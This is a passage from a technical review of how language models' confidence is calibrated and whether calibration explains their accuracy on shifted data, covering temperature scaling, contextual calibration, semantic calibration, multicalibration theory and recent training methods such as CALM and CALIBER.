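| | BERT | 79.4 | 34.5 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5 | 41.7 | 1.8 | 11.9 |

On MNLI and HellaSWAG, the pretrained models are both more accurate and better calibrated than ESIM, as the calibration explanation predicts. On tweets they are about three points more accurate but no better calibrated, so something else must explain their higher accuracy there.

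Temperature scaling, a common correction for miscalibration, divides a model's log-odds by a number $T$ chosen on held-out data. With two labels and $T = 2$, odds of 9:1 become 3:1, so 90% confidence becomes 75%. The more probable label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. With a temperature fitted on SNLI, RoBERTa's calibration error fell to 0.8 points on SNLI and 1.5 on MNLI. The model was still 12 points less accurate on MNLI than on SNLI, so calibration can evidently remain good under a shift that lowers accuracy.

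The same correction hardly helped on HellaSWAG, where the error stayed at 11.2. RoBERTa needed a temperature of 1.10 on SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSWAG, so no single value could suit both.

Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct label 90% of the probability and split the remaining 10% among the others. It reduced RoBERTa's calibration error on HellaSWAG from 11.9 to 2.1, but raised it on SWAG from 1.8 to 8.8. Presumably the model became less confident on both datasets, which made it too cautious on SWAG, the easier one, and about right on HellaSWAG. A low calibration error on shifted data therefore does not show that a model is calibrated in each domain.

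Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned five kinds of pretrained model for sentiment classification on 25,000 IMDb film reviews, then tested them on 12,500 other IMDb reviews and 19,000 Yelp restaurant reviews. All five were less well calibrated on Yelp than on IMDb, and calibration was also worse on out-of-domain data in natural language inference and commonsense reasoning. The larger versions were slightly worse calibrated than the smaller ones on IMDb but better on Yelp. ELECTRA had the lowest prediction error and the lowest, or nearly the lowest, calibration error.

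Models with lower calibration error on shifted data also made fewer mistakes on it. Xiao and colleagues connect this with the theorem by Shalit and his collaborators, but some of the correlation follows from how calibration error is calculated. If two models are both 98% confident in every answer, and one is right 96% of the time and the other 90%, their calibration errors are 2 and 8 points, and the gap is due entirely to accuracy. The models also differ in pretraining, which could affect both calibration and accuracy. BERT was pretrained on 16 GB of text, while the other four were pretrained on between 85 and 161 GB.

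### Correcting a bias towards one label

Research on prompted models also uses "calibration" to mean removing a bias towards one answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, explicitly distinguish this from matching confidence to accuracy. They found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near its end and words that are common in pretraining text. With four SST-2 examples in the prompt, the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on their order.

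To estimate the bias, they replaced the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 gave this input a 61.8% probability of being positive. They then divided each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

$$q(y) \propto \frac{p(y \mid \text{review})}{p(y \mid \text{"N/A"})}.$$

Suppose a review gets 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative". The ratios are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the corrected probability of "positive" is 46% and the answer changes to "negative". With two labels, the correction raises the threshold for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs. The table shows the effect on SST-2 accuracy, in per cent.

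| GPT-3 version | Examples in the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 0 | 57.2 | 71.4 |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 8 | 54.0 | 82.0 |
| 175 billion parameters | 0 | 71.6 | 75.8 |
| 175 billion parameters | 8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

The smaller model could already separate praise from complaint much better than its uncorrected accuracy suggests. If a prompted model transfers poorly to tweets, then, the cause may be a poorly placed threshold rather than a failure to recognise sentiment in them.

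Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) note in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* that the correction implicitly assumes all labels are equally common. That is roughly true of SST-2, but on a test set with 85% positive reviews the correction could lower accuracy.

Estienne and colleagues also examined the label probabilities of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on five classification tasks. Its answers were better than chance on all five, but on every task except SST-2 its probabilities had worse cross-entropy than always predicting the overall label frequencies. Fine-tuning improved both the answers and the probabilities in most cases but left the model overconfident. Stopping training early improved the probabilities without reducing the number of errors. These tests involved no distribution shift, so a model's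 accuracy and the quality of its probabilities can differ even without one.

### Grouping answers by meaning

When a model answers in free text, its confidence in an answer is spread over many wordings. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the wordings that mean the same thing. If $B$ assigns each possible answer $z$ to a group, the probability of group $k$ for question $x$ is

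$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p_\theta(z \mid x).$$

The researchers draw 50 answers per question and group them by meaning, using simple text rules or another language model. If 35 answers mean Paris, 10 Rome and 5 Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. The model has semantic calibration if, among all questions with 70% confidence, the most common answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. For sentiment classification, the groups would be the labels.

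It is not obvious that pretraining should produce this, since the loss concerns one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues begin their explanation with a theorem about adjustments that multiply the probability of every wording in the top group by the same factor, which may depend on the model's confidence, and then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. A model is perfectly calibrated on a dataset if and only if no such adjustment lowers its cross-entropy loss there.

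Take again the model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. The part of its loss that depends on the top group's probability is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696.$$

Lowering the confidence to 60% reduces this part of the loss to 0.673. The relative probabilities within the top group of wordings and among the other answers stay the same, so the total loss falls by 0.023. If the model had been right on 70% of the questions, any change to its confidence would have raised the loss, because the loss is lowest when confidence equals the true frequency. The same reasoning applies at every level of confidence.

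A model writes token by token, however, so it has to spread such an adjustment over its next-token probabilities. Suppose it can begin its answer in three ways:

| First token | Probability | Chance that the answer will mean Paris | Probability after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 35% | 100% | 30% |
| "It's" | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| "Rome" | 15% | 0% | 20% |

The chance of continuing with Paris after "It's" must also fall, from 70% to 60%. The total probability of Paris is then 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 60%. Working out these numbers requires an estimate of how likely the model is to give each answer after each beginning, but not knowledge of which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given this estimate, a small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment.

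The remaining step assumes that pretraining has already made any adjustment that is easy to learn and would lower the loss. There is no full proof of this, but it is a fairly weak assumption, since it allows the model to be far from the lowest possible loss in other respects.

### Three predictions

If this mechanism is right, base models (pretrained models without further training) will be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning and similar methods may destroy this calibration because they do not minimise cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, may also destroy it because a model cannot predict its final answer before it has finished reasoning.

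Over 650 experiments tested these predictions on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

In a comparison of three models based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers), was clearly miscalibrated. The theory predicts this pattern, because fine-tuning on examples still minimises cross-entropy and preference optimisation does not. The result also means that the claim "instruction tuning breaks calibration" is too broad.

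Chain-of-thought reasoning can make a model more accurate but worse calibrated. With it, base models became underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the 50 attempts reached it. If 30 attempts agree on the right answer, for example, the model's confidence in it is only 60%.

Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. Calibration was better where this prediction was easier to learn. The comparison includes both direct answers and reasoning, so this pattern may largely reflect the difference between the two.

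Among base models that answered directly, more accurate models were not better calibrated, and even those with under 1 billion parameters were well calibrated. If nearly all base models are about equally well calibrated, calibration cannot explain why some are more accurate than others. It could still help to explain why pretrained models as a group transfer better than older ones. By contrast, Naganuma and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration improved together in larger image models, and earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that larger language models were better calibrated.

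### What this requires of the pretraining data

Strictly, the argument covers only the model's training distribution. A model with the lowest average loss may still be easy to improve on a particular dataset. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore assume that each test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining distribution. They would not expect the same result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it does not meet this condition.

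In the example, correcting the model's overconfidence lowered its loss on the affected questions by 0.023. If such questions are rare in the pretraining data, the correction barely changes the average loss, so training is unlikely to make it unless it also lowers the loss on other text. Calibration of this kind therefore depends on how well the pretraining data covers such questions, and it cannot be a wholly separate explanation of transfer.

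To be calibrated on several datasets at once, a model must also tell which dataset a question comes from. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this easy for their datasets, which look quite different. But recognising the source also lets a large network use a separate rule for each dataset, a possibility that Shalit's theorem for linear classifiers leaves out. A language model's calibration on many familiar datasets is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than a linear classifier's.

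### Calibration on many groups in large networks

A related theorem connects calibration with scale. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, ask whether minimising an ordinary loss is enough to make a network calibrated on many overlapping groups. Their groups are all those that a smaller network with $k$ nodes can identify from an input $x$ and the prediction $f(x)$. If $c$ is the output of such a network, between −1 and 1, and $y$ is the true label, 0 or 1, they require

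$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(x, f(x))\,(y - f(x))\bigr]\bigr| \le \gamma.$$

They prove that a network with $n$ nodes satisfies this with $\gamma = \sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}$ if its mean squared error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for its size. This holds for every $n$ except at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ unlucky sizes. A similar result holds for cross-entropy. The proof is short:

1. If the requirement fails for some small network $c$, adding a multiple of its output to $f$ lowers the loss by more than $\gamma^2$, that is, by more than $\alpha + \varepsilon$.
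2. The combined network has only $k+2$ more nodes. So either $f$ was not within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss for its size, or $k+2$ extra nodes improve the best loss by more than $\alpha$.
3. The best loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so improvements that large can occur at no more than $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes.

The theorem requires the network to be near the best that its size allows, even if that is far from the true probabilities. But it can allow many unlucky sizes. For groups that a network of 1,000 nodes can identify, with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, $\alpha$ must be 0.0001, which allows about 10 million unlucky sizes. Those are at most 1% of the sizes up to a billion nodes, but they could include every size below 10 million.

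The guarantee also weakens for small groups. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the average error can be up to 10 percentage points in a group that makes up 10% of the data. For a group that makes up 1%, the bound is 100 points, which is useless. Lowering it to 10 points would require $\gamma = 0.001$, which allows about a billion unlucky network sizes. A group one tenth as common may therefore need a network a hundred times as large for the same bound.

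Błasiok and colleagues note that their result concerns what networks of a given size can represent and does not cover the algorithms people use to train them. Nakkiran and colleagues cite it as partial support for their assumption about easy improvements. The result does not apply to text from outside the training distribution.

### Whether confidence carries over to new domains

By Shalit's lemma, if a model is invariant across domains, one correction to its outputs can fix its calibration in all of them. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a rough test of whether one correction is enough for language models. They took four models that had become overconfident through training on human preferences, and fitted a temperature for each. They then measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic, medical and scientific subjects.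 In one setting they fitted the temperatures on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and in the other on data from the same collection as the test questions. The table gives calibration errors, here as fractions.

| Model | No correction | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
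| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature transferred almost perfectly for OLMo, but it left Llama and Vicuna worse calibrated than they were without correction. Alpaca answers are free text and the test answers are single letters, so part of the failure may come from the change in format rather than subject.

Changing the model itself worked better. Jin and colleagues developed CALM, which trains the model's weights together with a separate scaling factor for each token. It favours less concentrated predictions as long as the model still fits its training answers. After training on Alpaca, all four models were better calibrated on the multiple-choice questions. In a second test, they kept the answer format fixed, training on factual questions from PopQA and testing on others from TriviaQA. CALM lowered the average error from 0.085 to 0.067,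 while the three other training methods they tried raised it.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state their confidence in words, once before reasoning and once after answering. The training rewarded the first statement for matching the share of the model's attempts that succeeded, and the second for matching whether that particular answer was right. It used only mathematics problems with numerical answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the calibration error of the second statement fell from 0.208 to 0.028 on new mathematics problems, from 0.276 to 0.082 on TriviaQA, and from 0.419 to 0.093 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On SimpleQA, where the model answered only 5% of the questions correctly, the error fell from 0.720 to 0.296. The improvement carried over to every dataset, though calibration remained worse outside mathematics.

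Reading confidence from a model's internal activations gives a less favourable result. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of five open models to predict whether an answer would be right. On factual questions, the classifiers' calibration error was 0.17 to 0.18 lower than that of the confidence the models stated in words, so the activations contained information about reliability that the stated confidence did not reflect. Kale then trained predictors to estimate, before the model answers, how confident such a classifier would be afterwards. They worked on new datasets of the same type, such as a third set of factual questions after training on two others. They did substantially worse across types, for instance from factual recall to mathematics.

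This suggests that much of what the predictors learned was specific to one type of question, though it does not rule out a more general signal in the activations. Training only on factual questions does not penalise a predictor for using cues that work only on those questions, such as how well known a name is. Training on several types of question at once would penalise the use of such cues.

### Whether better calibration raises accuracy

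Finlay and colleagues come close to testing whether the better calibrated of two otherwise similar models transfers better. They trained the same starting models with different rewards, then measured accuracy and calibration on shifted data. They rewarded one version only for correct answers and the CALIBER version for calibration as well. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, followed by calibration error.

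| Test | Parameters | Starting model | Reward for correct answers only | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 7B | 35.7 / 0.419 | 38.6 / 0.609 | 38.2 / 0.093 |
| GPQA | 30B | 54.0 / 0.248 | 59.9 / 0.400 | 58.0 / 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 62.9 / 0.276 | 64.5 / 0.317 | 63.0 / 0.082 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 52.6 / 0.298 | 57.4 / 0.418 | 57.0 / 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5.1 / 0.720 | 4.9 / 0.789 | 5.0 / 0.296 |
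| SimpleQA | 30B | 3.6 / 0.887 | 5.1 / 0.942 | 4.9 / 0.399 |

Training that rewarded only correct answers worsened calibration in all six cases but raised accuracy in five, so a model's final output does not need to be well calibrated for the model to improve on shifted data. Better calibration did not bring an advantage either, since CALIBER had far lower calibration errors than the version trained only for correct answers but was slightly less accurate in five of the six cases.

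In another comparison, Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the two statements of confidence. Calibration error was higher with the swapped targets in all six cases. Accuracy was higher in three and lower in three, as one would expect if calibration and accuracy were unrelated.

CALM improved calibration but sometimes lowered accuracy considerably. On the multiple-choice questions, Mistral-7B's calibration error fell from 0.335 to 0.082, while its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Llama and OLMo also lost some accuracy, and only Vicuna gained, by a quarter of a point. On TriviaQA, however, CALM did not lower accuracy.

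These results are limited evidence about transfer in general. *CALIBER* measures confidence as a number the model writes, which may differ from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. The starting models already had some training beyond pretraining, and none of the tests concerns sentiment. The gpt-3.5-turbo results on tweets support the same conclusion, since that model transferred well after instruction tuning, but Yuan and colleagues compared only its accuracy.

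A narrower version of the explanation is that being calibrated during pretraining might lead a model to develop features that hold across domains, which it could keep even after later training has made its stated confidence less calibrated. Kale's finding that activations contain better confidence information than the models express is compatible with this. Testing it would require pretraining two models of the same size on the same text, one with an added penalty for miscalibration within each domain, and comparing their accuracy on a kind of text that neither had seen. Comparing models after pretraining cannot test it, because they all start from the same features.
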